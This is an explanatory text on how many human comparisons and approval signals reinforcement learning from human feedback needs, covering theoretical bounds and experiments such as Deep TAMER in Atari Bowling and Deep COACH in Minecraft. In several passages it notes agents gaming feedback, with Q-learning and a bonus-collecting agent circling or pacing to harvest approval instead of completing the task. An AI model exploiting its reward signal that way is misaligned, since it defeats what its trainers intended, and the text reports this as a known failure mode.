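An agent choosing between A and B only needs to know which is better, but when outcomes are uncertain, it may also need to know how much better. Suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C, and the agent can either have B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. The judge's order of preference doesn't settle which choice is wiser. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved a general result of this kind in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). If the judge always picks the option with the higher reward, comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined, however many the agent collects.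 The agent can only learn how much better one option is than another from the judge's occasional mistakes.

### Where the exponential factor comes from

Comparisons give an agent estimates of probabilities, which it must convert into rewards. Dividing an error in the probability p by p(1 − p), the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, gives the resulting error in the reward. At a reward gap of 8, the slope is about 1/2,980, so an error of 0.0001 in the probability produces an error of 0.3 in the reward. If rewards span a range R, the slope at the largest gap is roughly e^−R. Early bounds had to cover the case where an agent compares options at opposite ends of the range, so the number of comparisons in those bounds grew exponentially with R.

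The factor appears in the bound of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the option. For a language model, these could be the numbers it computes just before its final layer. A standard statistical method, maximum likelihood, then fits the weights to n comparisons that people have already made. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

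√((d + ln(1/δ)) / (α²n)),

where α is a lower limit on the slope. Twice as many features need about twice as many comparisons, and halving the error needs four times as many. The range of rewards matters much more. If the largest reward allowed rises from 1 to 8, the bound requires about 340,000 times as many comparisons for the same error.

A small error by this measure doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the measure gives little weight to errors on features that the comparisons rarely covered. A rarely compared option can get a high estimated reward by luck, and an agent that takes the option with the highest estimate will then pick it. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which such an agent loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. A pessimistic agent, which lowers its estimates for options it knows little about, loses an amount that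 shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimated weights improved for both agents, but only the pessimistic agent's choices improved. They see this as a justification for the common practice of penalising a language model for moving far from its starting point during training.

### Comparing single actions

The same paper also covers a judge who compares two actions in the same situation by their long-term value under the best policy. This is approval given as comparisons, and the error bound for learning from it has the same form as the bound for learning from comparisons of whole episodes.

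Approval still has two likely advantages. The total reward of an episode with H steps can be H times as large as a single reward, which makes α exponentially small in H. The values of two actions in the same situation often differ much less, even in a long task, because the agent can recover from many mistakes. In the five-square corridor, with later rewards discounted by 0.9 per step, moving right from square 2 is worth 0.9 and moving left is worth 0.73. It is hard to tell which of two such close actions is better, but choosing the worse one loses little reward.

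An agent that learns from approval also doesn't need to find a policy that maximises a learned reward. Zhu and colleagues prove their guarantee for comparisons of whole episodes by assuming that the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions.

Judgments about the best policy's values don't directly give the agent a cautious estimate of any other policy's value, so it is hard to make the agent pessimistic. This is a drawback when the comparisons cover the situations poorly, and Zhu and colleagues left it as an open problem. As before, the judge also has to know the long-term values.

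### The same number of environment steps

A comparison contains less information than a reward, since anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preference. Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can still learn from comparisons without needing more experience than it would with rewards. They did this by putting a program between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The program keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with people's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of some behaviour, the program checks whether these functions roughly agree on it. If they do, it returns the reward from one of them. If they disagree, it has people compare the behaviour with a fixed reference sample many times, converts the share of wins into a reward, and discards functions that don't fit. As the set shrinks, the program needs people's comparisons less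 often.

This uses exactly as many episodes as the reinforcement learning algorithm would need with real rewards, provided that algorithm can tolerate small errors in the rewards. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, a theoretical paper from 2024, summarizes the result by saying that learning from human feedback needs no more samples than standard reinforcement learning. That is correct, but "samples" here means interactions with the environment, and the human judgments are needed in addition to these.

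For a problem with H steps, S situations and A actions, and no way of generalising between situations, the two totals are of order

H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons,

where ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. With 100 steps, 10,000 situations, four actions and α = 0.2, this comes to 100 comparisons per environment step, ignoring constants and logarithms. Judging every step once would be cheaper.

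The agent needs far fewer comparisons when it can generalise. If the reward depends on only 20 features, 20 replaces SA in the formula for the number of comparisons, and the total falls by a factor of four million, to one comparison per 40,000 environment steps. People teach only the reward, which can be simple even in a very large environment. These figures are upper limits, and Wang and colleagues think that algorithms designed specifically for comparisons could need considerably fewer.

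All this assumes α is not tiny. In the calculation above, people compare single steps by their immediate reward. If they compare whole episodes of 100 steps instead, the totals can differ by 100, and under the Bradley-Terry model 1/α² then has 87 digits.

Wang and colleagues found that, in the standard model of rankings, asking a person to rank K items at once reduces the number of questions by a factor of about K. They suspect this is an artefact of the model. The reduction relies on showing a person several copies of the same two items and treating her verdicts on them as independent, which a real person's verdicts would not be.

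A learned reward is not essential either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) presents an algorithm that learns a policy directly from comparisons and whose bound resembles those for ordinary reinforcement learning. The bound grows with the inverse square of the gap in preference probability, so closely matched options again require the most comparisons.

### Avoiding the exponential factor

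The exponential factor comes from comparing the wrong pairs. Suppose an agent has to learn which of two good answers is better, one with a reward of 8 and the other 9. If it compares each of them with a poor answer worth 0, both win almost every time, and it needs about 55,000 comparisons to tell them apart with 95% confidence. If it compares them with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time and 11 comparisons are enough.

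*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into an algorithm for language models. Many earlier methods compared the current model's answers with those of the original model. As training went on, the current model won nearly every time, so the comparisons stopped being informative. In each round of the new algorithm, the model learns to beat a fixed opponent, and the improved model becomes the opponent for the next round.

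The proof relies on two facts. An answer that leads its opponent by no more than 1 in reward is on the informative part of the curve. There, a shortfall in win probability translates into a shortfall in reward at most 20R times as large, where the earlier analysis had a factor of e^R. And even against a weak opponent, a round of training improves the model by at least a fixed amount, so the number of rounds needed is only about R. In total, the algorithm needs on the order of

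d·R⁷·ln(N)/ε²

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. Other researchers had suspected that the exponential factor was unavoidable, so this is real progress. But R⁷ is a steep price. Ignoring constants, it is larger than e^R until R reaches about 22, at which point the judge would pick the worst answer over the best only once in 3.6 billion comparisons. Compared with bounds that contain e^(2R), as the one from Zhu and colleagues does, the new bound is better from about R = 7. The proof also assumes that the probability of each preference is a weighted sum of d known features, though an appendix relaxes this.

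In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the algorithm reached a final win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for a method without deliberate exploration. A reward model made all the judgments during training, so the experiments show a small performance gain but don't measure how much human time the algorithm would save.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that some earlier algorithms can be exponentially slow, so their exponential upper bounds don't simply reflect weak proofs. In one example, option A has a reward of 1 and options B and C have a reward of 0. The algorithm favours options that might be much better than a benchmark, which here is mostly A. If it compares B with C first, it has no data on how either compares with A, so its optimistic estimates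 put both far above A. It then keeps comparing B with C, which provides no information about A.

The algorithm has at least a 16% chance of remaining stuck for ½·e^(R/β) rounds, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For R = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds when β = 0.1 and 240 million when β = 0.05. Language model developers have used values of β as small as 0.01 or 0.02. Another example shows that always comparing with a poor fixed opponent can also waste exponentially many rounds.

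Li and Yan suggest comparing an answer from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. Their bound on the total loss over T rounds grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with no exponential factor. Under this bound, the number of rounds needed to get the average loss down to ε grows like ε^−(β+2), which for a small β is close to the usual ε^−2. The result covers only choices from a fixed list of options, without different prompts or sequences of actions. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable when the exponential factor is removed.

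### What higher accuracy costs in human judgments

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate totals for environment interaction and human judgments. Its algorithm must maximise helpfulness while keeping every policy it runs, including those tried only for information, within set limits on harm. Without learning a reward model, it changes the policy slightly in many random directions at each stage, and people judge whether the resulting behaviour is more helpful and less harmful than before. They also judge whether the current behaviour is acceptable at all, so that the algorithm can keep a safe distance from the limits.

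As ε becomes very small, the algorithm needs on the order of ε^−6 trajectories (recorded runs of behaviour) and ε^−8 human answers. Halving ε therefore multiplies the trajectories needed by 64 and the human answers by 256. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.1 requires a million trajectories and 100 million answers, while ε = 0.05 requires 64 million trajectories and 25.6 billion answers.

The number of trajectories grows at the same rate as in a similar method that observes real rewards, so the only extra data human feedback requires is the answers. Each answer is a yes or a no, and the algorithm has to ask several people about each trajectory to estimate how good it was. Converting their votes into a reward introduces a bias of order 1/M when M people vote. Asking more people about each trajectory reduces this bias, while collecting more trajectories doesn't, so the number of answers per trajectory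 has to quadruple each time ε is halved.

These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and others may do better. Wang and colleagues' bounds grow only like ε^−2, so halving ε multiplies both totals by four, though their method doesn't guarantee safety during training. The full bounds of Chen, Huang and colleagues also include a d³ε^−5 term for trajectories and a d⁵ε^−7 term for answers, where d is the number of policy parameters. With ten parameters, the d⁵ε^−7 term is the larger one until ε falls below 0.00001. For a neural network, these terms would dominate at any realistic accuracy, and halving ε would then multiply the answers by 128 and the trajectories by 32.

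### What the bounds leave out

The Bradley-Terry model, like the calculation for the tree, assumes that a judge's mistakes are independent. If a judge prefers longer answers whether or not they are better, even 600 comparisons will not correct the bias, and we will wrongly become confident that longer answers are better. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and then no reward function fits them. For such cases, Wang and colleagues replace the best policy with one that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other, choosing at random if necessary. If A is always preferred to B, B to C and C to A, this policy chooses each a third of the time. They also assume that the curve relating rewards to choices is known exactly, and prove that when it is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even with just two candidates.

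Neural networks don't fit the assumptions well either. Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed and learn only how to weight them, but in practice training changes the features too. If d were the number of weights in a large language model, the bound would require billions of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents with thousands of comparisons, using networks that had far more weights than comparisons to learn from. Networks evidently generalise from judgments in a way that these bounds don't account for, and nobody can directly determine the right value of d for a given network and task.

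Prior knowledge matters for the same reason. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, an agent that starts with a small set of plausible reward functions needs to ask fewer questions. Pretraining on human text presumably has a similar effect, which would fit Christiano's argument about agents that can infer what people want. Zhu and colleagues list a theory of the whole process, from pretraining through the reward model to the final policy, as an open problem. Without one, the bounds are a better guide to which factors increase the number of judgments needed than to how many a particular agent will need.

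## Can fifteen minutes of approval teach an agent an Atari game?

Fifteen minutes of approval were enough to teach an agent Bowling, an Atari game that reward-driven agents of the time played badly even after tens of millions of steps. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people train one agent each, with about 1,000 judgments per agent. The agents learned only from these judgments, without using the game's score, and by the end they played better on average than a professional game tester. Approval alone has worked less well in harder games, and later researchers have mostly combined it with the game's own reward.

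### How TAMER learns

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. A person watches the agent play and occasionally signals whether its behaviour is good or bad, for instance with +1 or −1. TAMER assumes that these signals come from a hidden function H(s, a), which the trainer has in her head but could not write down. The agent fits an estimate Ĥ to the signals and takes the action with the highest Ĥ in each situation.

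The agent can explore without acting at random. If it keeps doing something the trainer dislikes, the predicted signal for that action falls until another action has the highest prediction, and the agent tries that one.

Before 2017, researchers had shown TAMER working only on problems where a few numbers describe the situation, but an Atari agent sees images. Warnell and colleagues gave their Bowling agent the two most recent screens in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. The original TAMER predicts the trainer's signal with a linear model, a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a poor way to tell from pixel brightnesses whether a ball is lined up with the pins.

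### What Deep TAMER adds

Deep TAMER replaces the weighted sum with a deep neural network. Such a network normally needs far more data to learn what is on the screen than a trainer's signals can provide, so Warnell and colleagues trained the image-processing part in advance, without any human judgments. They collected screens from an agent playing at random and trained two networks together on them. The first, the encoder, compressed each screen into a much shorter list of numbers, and the second rebuilt the screen from that list. Training continued until the rebuilt screens were close to the originals. The researchers then fixed the encoder's 76,035 parameters and used the trainer's signals to train only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each action.

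The trainer also reacts late. By the time she has pressed a button, the agent has moved on and is doing something else. Deep TAMER deals with this by applying each signal to everything the agent did between 4 and 0.2 seconds earlier. For one signal h and one step, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

ℓ = w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the probability that the trainer meant that step. Warnell and colleagues assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds is equally likely. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so a step lasts 0.05 seconds and the window of 3.8 seconds covers 76 steps. Each of them has a w of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013, and all other steps have a w of 0. If the network predicts a signal of 0.2 for one of the 76 steps and the trainer gives a 1, the loss for that step is 0.013 × 0.8², or about 0.008. Training then moves the prediction towards 1.

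All 76 steps receive the same praise, although the trainer may have had only one of them in mind. So the agent still faces a credit assignment problem, but over four seconds instead of a whole game, and averaging over many signals solves it.

Finally, the agent stores every signal, along with the steps it covers, and learns from it repeatedly. A new signal changes the network immediately, so the trainer soon sees the effect of her feedback. Every ten steps, the network also learns from a random sample of old signals. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, so about five in seven updates reused old feedback.

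Whether this reuse is sound depends on how one interprets the signals. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, point out that TAMER, unlike COACH, assumes the trainer's standard does not change with the agent's policy. Under that assumption, a judgment from the third minute is still valid in the fourteenth, whereas under COACH's interpretation, replaying old signals could well do harm.

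### Nine trainers and a bowling alley

The Bowling agent has four actions: do nothing, move up, move down and bowl. It moves a character up or down to choose where to release the ball, bowls, and can then make the ball spin up or down once on its way to the pins. A game has ten frames with the usual ten-pin scoring, except that there are no extra balls after the tenth frame, so the highest possible score is 270.

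Nine people trained agents with Deep TAMER and five with the original TAMER. Each trainer first played two games of Bowling to get to know it and to give the researchers a measure of her skill. She then spent 10 unrecorded minutes practising giving feedback and could ask the researchers questions. The researchers then reset the agent, and she trained it for 15 minutes. A session typically produced on the order of 1,000 feedback signals, or about one per second.

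On average, the Deep TAMER agents passed the trainers' own average score after 7 minutes and the professional tester's score after 15. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a later study of human feedback in Atari games, puts the tester's score at about 150 and Deep TAMER's average at around 180.

Six of the nine agents finished with a better score than the person who had trained them. The comparison with the professional tester is better evidence, because two games are a rough measure of anyone's skill, and if agents and trainers had been equally good, six or more of the nine agents would still have come out ahead about a quarter of the time. An agent could overtake its trainer because, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues note, a trainer has to judge the behaviour accurately, which doesn't require being good at the game. She may know exactly where the ball should start to spin and still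 press the button too late when she plays.

Agents trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Their trainers followed the same procedure and the agents saw the same screens, so learning also depended on how well the agent generalised from the trainer's signals. Warnell and colleagues think the original TAMER probably failed because its model was linear. Deep TAMER's memory of old signals may also have helped, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

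### The count of steps and judgments

Warnell and colleagues compared Deep TAMER with two reward-driven algorithms, Double DQN from 2015 and A3C from 2016. Neither learned a useful policy in 15 minutes, although A3C ran 16 copies of the game in parallel. Published agents of this kind scored between 35 and 70 after full training.

| | Deep TAMER | Reward-driven agents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | about 18,000 | 50 to 100 million |
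| Playing time at 20 steps per second | 15 minutes | 29 to 58 days |
| Human judgments | about 1,000 | none |
| Average score | about 180 | 35 to 70 |

Deep TAMER needed roughly 2,800 to 5,600 times fewer steps, and its agents scored more than twice as much. This count excludes the random play used to train the encoder, which took steps but no human time. The difference in waiting time is smaller because a simulator can run much faster than a person can watch. Christiano and colleagues needed a day for 50 million steps, which is about a hundred times as long as a Deep TAMER session.

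Deep TAMER's trainers came close to judging every step, and they needed fifteen minutes instead of years. With 1,000 signals that each covered 76 steps, the average step received about four. Deep TAMER made this practical by reducing the number of steps, whereas a learned reward keeps the steps and reduces the share that people judge. Warnell and colleagues estimated that the method of Christiano and colleagues needs on the order of 10 million steps in a simulator while people are answering. That is practical for an Atari game but would be an obstacle for a robot with no simulator.

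The baselines were not unusually weak for their time. Xiao and colleagues reported a best published score of 70.5 on Bowling for Double DQN, and even lower scores for two newer algorithms, Rainbow and IMPALA. Reward-driven methods have improved since then, so the gap need not be as large as the table shows for 2017.

### Why Bowling suits approval

An agent in Bowling makes hundreds of moves per game, but very few matter. The outcome of a throw depends on where the character stands, when the ball starts to spin and in which direction. The same scene repeats for every throw, up to twenty times in a game, so the agent can reuse what it learns from one judgment within seconds.

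The game's own reward is misleading. Xiao and colleagues explain that when a player knocks down all the pins in one turn, the reward doesn't arrive until the end of the next turn, together with that turn's reward. Suppose an agent bowls a strike and then knocks down 3 pins and 4 pins. By the usual rules, the strike is worth 10 + 3 + 4 = 17 points and the second frame is worth 7, so the agent receives nothing after its perfect throw and 24 points after a mediocre frame. An algorithm that learns only from the score needs a lot of experience to identify which throw earned the points. A person can judge the throw when the pins fall, and can often tell even earlier whether the ball is well placed.

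This makes Bowling more like the earlier tree with a million leaves than the corridor with two buttons per cell. If that explains Deep TAMER's success, its lead should shrink in a version of Bowling where the reward comes promptly.

Two studies from the same laboratory at Duke University used such a version of Bowling, though for other purposes. The agent makes one decision per roll, choosing three numbers that set the ball's starting position, how far it travels before turning, and the direction of the turn. Immediately after each of the ten rolls, it receives a reward for the pins knocked down. Each study had fifty participants with no prior training, many more than the original test. Deep TAMER could originally choose only from a short list of actions, so the researchers had to adapt it to a continuous range.

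*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) gave trainers ten minutes and found that all methods performed about equally well on this game, including reward-driven learning without human help. In *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), trainers had five minutes. With the 15 trainers who had done best on a set of cognitive tests, Deep TAMER scored about 10 points more than the reward-driven agents, out of a possible 100. In the original game, Deep TAMER led Double DQN by about 110 points out of 270.

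These results fit the explanation but don't settle it, because the new version changed both the timing of the reward and the number of decisions, and each test of an agent was only one game.

### Harder games and faster ones

The Duke researchers also tried two maze games. In Find Treasure, the agent searches for a treasure and sees only the parts of the maze it has already been near. In Hide-and-Seek, it has to catch an opponent that runs away. In both games, the agent gets 10 points for success and loses 1 point for every step.

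In the *CREW* tests, Deep TAMER learned Find Treasure faster than the reward-driven agents but did no better than them at Hide-and-Seek. Zhang, Ji and Chen concluded that it has difficulty with more complex tasks. Slow feedback may be part of the problem. People with quicker reflexes trained better Hide-and-Seek agents, presumably because their signals arrived sooner after the behaviour they were judging. A two-second delay matters little in Bowling, where the ball is usually still the only thing happening, but in a chase the situation may reverse in that time.

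GUIDE, the method from the other Duke study, did better in the maze. The trainer moves the mouse over a window to show how well the agent is doing, which gives a graded signal at every step instead of an occasional good or bad. The algorithm treats this signal as a reward, adds it to the game's own reward and maximises the sum. A second network learns to imitate the trainer and replaces her after ten minutes. In the maze games, GUIDE reached a success rate up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without human feedback and 50% higher than Deep TAMER. It matched the reward-driven agents in half the time.

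It is hard to say which change made the difference. GUIDE had graded signals and a game reward, which Deep TAMER lacked, and it also took longer-term results into account rather than only the next judgment. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a successor that applies preference-based learning to live feedback, describes GUIDE's game reward as sparse and coming at the end. The human signal gives the agent feedback during the long wait for that reward, and the reward keeps the agent from settling for behaviour that only looks promising.

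Human time was cheap in these experiments. The GUIDE study paid each participant $20 for a session that covered all three games and the cognitive tests, slightly less than the computing cost of one of the 2017 Atari runs.

### Adding approval to the score

Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem of late reactions by replacing live feedback with feedback on recordings. Their method, FRESH, shows a person recordings of the agent's play, slowed down if necessary. The person rates actions, and optionally situations, as good or bad, and can skip any they are unsure about. A network learns to predict these ratings, and the agent gets a small bonus on top of the game's reward whenever it takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

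On Bowling, FRESH averaged 187 points. Deep TAMER had reached about 180 without using the game's score, so the score added little, if anything. Agents that received only judgments of actions did almost as well as agents that also received judgments of situations, but judgments of situations alone were not enough to guide the learning.

The other game, Skiing, is harder. The player steers down a slope through gates as quickly as possible, and the reward for the gates comes only at the end of the run. FRESH matched a human expert, with an average score of −4,400. But when Xiao and colleagues let the network trained on human judgments choose the actions alone, which is essentially approval-based learning, it did worse than the combination of judgments and reward. The person also gave 5,000 judgments before the agent started to learn, compared with 500 for Bowling.

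With this combination, the agent may go round in circles collecting bonuses, like the one that paced in the five-square corridor. Xiao and colleagues saw this as a risk early in training, when the judgments were still few and not very varied, so they penalized the agent whenever the screen hardly changed from one moment to the next.

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get more out of each judgment. In their method, EXPAND, the trainer calls an action good or bad and also marks the parts of the screen that matter, such as the cars ahead in the racing game Enduro. The program makes several copies of the picture with the unmarked parts blurred and trains the agent to make the same decision on all of them. The agent learns from the game's reward at the same time.

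EXPAND was tested on Pong, Asterix, Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, mostly with simulated trainers that combined networks that had already learned the games with hand-written rules for marking the screen. In Pong, EXPAND came close to the best possible play with 35% fewer steps and judgments than methods that used only good-or-bad judgments. In Enduro, it needed 80,000 steps to reach a score that took DQN-TAMER, an earlier combination of approval and reward, 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, marking the screen brought no improvement over good-or-bad judgments alone. Simulated trainers never get tired or change their minds, so these figures probably overstate what people could achieve.

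Guan and colleagues ran one test with human trainers, on Enduro. They limited each game to 1,000 steps, because a full game can go on indefinitely and no trainer could keep up with it. In 30 minutes, people gave an average of 2,405 plain judgments or 2,026 judgments explained with marks, and the agents given marks learned considerably better from fewer judgments. An explained judgment took only about 19% longer than a plain one because software found the cars and lanes and followed them from frame to frame, so the trainer only had to remove the ones that didn't matter. However, the researchers ran each method just three times, and all the methods also learned from the game's reward, so the test doesn't show how well either kind of judgment would have taught Enduro without the score.

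## What did approval teach agents in Minecraft?

Agents in Minecraft have learned from approval alone to walk up to a gold block and to patrol the walls of a small room, in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 signals from a trainer. Most of what people do in Minecraft, a game about exploring and building in a three-dimensional world of blocks, is much harder. For the harder tasks, researchers have mostly combined human advice with a reward or trained agents on recordings of people playing.

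An experiment with a virtual dog suggests that people's feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving. Deep TAMER assumes that a trainer's standard stays fixed, but the agents in the small room learned with an algorithm that takes this dependence into account.

### The same step can earn praise or blame

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked paid online workers to train a dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. After each step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, whose labels included scolding and treats.

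Each worker watched the dog make three trips. The researchers had scripted all three, so the feedback didn't affect what the dog did. On the first two trips, workers saw either a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog that took an unnecessarily long way round them, or a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. On the third trip, every dog took the long way round. The table shows how people judged the first step of that trip.

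| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had done worse before, and to punish the same step otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, but those trainers might have been getting tired, which can't explain a change from praise to punishment.

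MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. Suppose three actions have long-term values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 for an agent that always takes the worst action, but 2 − 3 = −1 for one that always takes the best. Professional animal trainers deliberately use this pattern, rewarding a half-right behaviour until the animal has learned it and then demanding more.

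People's feedback matched the advantage only roughly, though. If a dog keeps taking the long way round, the advantage of doing so again is zero, but people gave it clearly negative feedback. They also punished the good dog's decline no more than the alright dog's lack of progress. They may well have been judging each dog partly against its past behavior and partly against a fixed idea of the right route.

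### How COACH learns

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the trainer's signal to change the policy directly. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, and the trainer gives a signal f for action a in situation s, the change is

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α sets the size of the change and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which θ has to move to make the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the trainer sees common actions more often than rare ones.

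In the five-square corridor, let a single number θ determine the chance of moving right from square 2, with π(right) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). An untrained agent has θ = 0 and moves right half the time. If it moves right and the trainer gives +1, the formula with α = 1 raises θ by 0.5, which raises the chance of moving right to 62%. A −1 for moving left has the same effect. If the trainer gives no signal, f is 0 and the policy does not change.

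If the trainer's signals equal the advantage on average, this is a standard policy gradient method, which improves the policy until no small change can improve it further. The trainer would need to know the agent's policy to give such signals exactly, so in practice she estimates it by watching. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can learn sub-optimal behaviour even from advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that they proved converges (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021).

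A trainer may also want to judge several actions at once, so COACH keeps a running total of recent policy directions, called an eligibility trace, in which older steps count for less. Each signal moves the policy along the whole trace, so it also affects earlier actions.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a common reward-driven algorithm, in a small grid with simulated trainers. They gave each algorithm three kinds of feedback:

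| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | Did best | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace, reasonably with one |
| Approval by a fixed standard | Did badly | Did best | Nearly matched TAMER |
| The exact advantage | Still did badly in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Q-learning did badly with fixed approval because it collected approval instead of finishing the task, like the pacing agent in the corridor. COACH handled a change of feedback best, which is useful when nobody knows how a trainer will behave.

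They also trained a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers used COACH to teach it five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget what it had learned.

The researchers traced this forgetting to how TAMER uses praise. They first taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, which added up to a large total, and then taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but when they gave it one small reward for this, it drove off. To use made-up numbers, if TAMER had predicted a signal of 10 for staying and 5 for driving, a reward of 1 would have fallen short of the prediction for staying and lowered it. With COACH, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

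### What Deep COACH adds

COACH had only worked with hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended it to learn from raw 84-by-84-pixel colour images from Minecraft, each made up of 21,168 numbers. The extended version, Deep COACH, represents the policy with a neural network, and most of its other changes aim to help the agent learn more from a few human signals.

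Like Deep TAMER, it uses a fixed encoder trained in advance, so the trainer's signals only have to adjust two small layers on top. This encoder was trained on 10,000 pictures from random play, and researchers can reuse it for other tasks in the same world.

Deep COACH stores experience in windows. A window contains up to ten steps and ends with a step that the trainer judged. After every step the agent takes, the algorithm picks 16 stored windows at random and learns from them again. Over 500 steps with fewer than 100 signals, it reuses each signal more than 80 times on average. For each window it computes the trace step by step,

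e ← λ·e + (π_now(a|s) / π_then(a|s)) · ∇ log π_now(a|s),

and multiplies the result by the trainer's signal. Here ∇ log π is another way of writing ∇π/π from the COACH formula. With the λ of 0.35 that Arumugam and colleagues used, the judged step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.35 and the one before that 0.12. The last three steps therefore receive about 96% of the credit, whereas Deep TAMER spread each signal evenly over 76 steps in Bowling.

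The fraction in the formula is an importance weight, which corrects for changes in the policy since the agent took the action. If the agent had a 50% chance of choosing the action then and has a 10% chance now, the old experience counts a fifth as much. This doesn't fully solve the problem of replaying old signals, because the weight changes how much old praise counts but can't turn it into the blame the trainer might give now.

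Two further changes make the agent easier to train. Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, because a trainer can't sensibly judge an agent that keeps switching at random. It also strongly rewards the policy for high entropy, meaning that its probabilities stay close to equal. If three actions have probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31%, one or two signals can change which is highest, but at 98%, 1% and 1% the trainer may have to repeat herself many times before she sees any effect. The agent therefore behaves consistently but changes quickly when corrected. Always taking the most probable action departs from the theory behind the importance weights, which requires the agent to sample its actions from the policy, but Arumugam and colleagues accepted this for the trainer's sake.

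### Two tasks in a small room

Both tasks took place in a room of 10 by 10 squares with a gold block in the middle. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. Arumugam and colleagues slowed Minecraft's clock to a fifth of its normal speed so that the trainers had time to react, and each step took a little over a second. Two of the authors were the trainers.

In the navigation task, the agent had to walk to the block within 200 steps. The researchers ran five trials each with Deep COACH, Deep TAMER and the original COACH, which used a linear policy on top of the same encoder. They recorded a score that the agent did not receive, with 200 points for reaching the block and −1 for each step. After a few episodes, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER reached the block consistently. The original COACH sometimes became so fixed on one action that no amount of feedback could change its behavior.

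In the patrol task, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. The researchers ran three trials of 500 steps with each algorithm and measured the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around it. Deep COACH learned to make regular circuits. Deep TAMER's agents circled more slowly, stopped often, and sometimes got stuck turning left and right. Arumugam and colleagues think this happened because successive feedback signals covered overlapping stretches of time, so credit for one turn also went to the opposite turn. The original COACH showed no regular pattern.

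Deep COACH's agents also sometimes forgot what they had learned. Late in training, they occasionally cut across the middle of the room after learning from an unlucky selection of old windows. They almost always recovered after a few more updates, while some of Deep TAMER's agents never did.

The trainers mostly gave negative signals at first and few signals of any kind by the end. Arumugam and colleagues think this confirms that feedback depends on the agent's policy. But the trainers had helped design an algorithm based on that assumption, so the dog experiment is better evidence.

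The whole patrol took fewer than 100 signals, a tenth of what Deep TAMER's trainers gave in Bowling, and only 500 environment steps. But *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the tasks "simplistic toy problems", and walking round an empty room is indeed much simpler than playing Minecraft. The count also leaves out the warm-up run before each trial and the "prolonged but informal tuning" the researchers used to choose the settings. They didn't test anyone unfamiliar with the algorithm or claim that most people would succeed.

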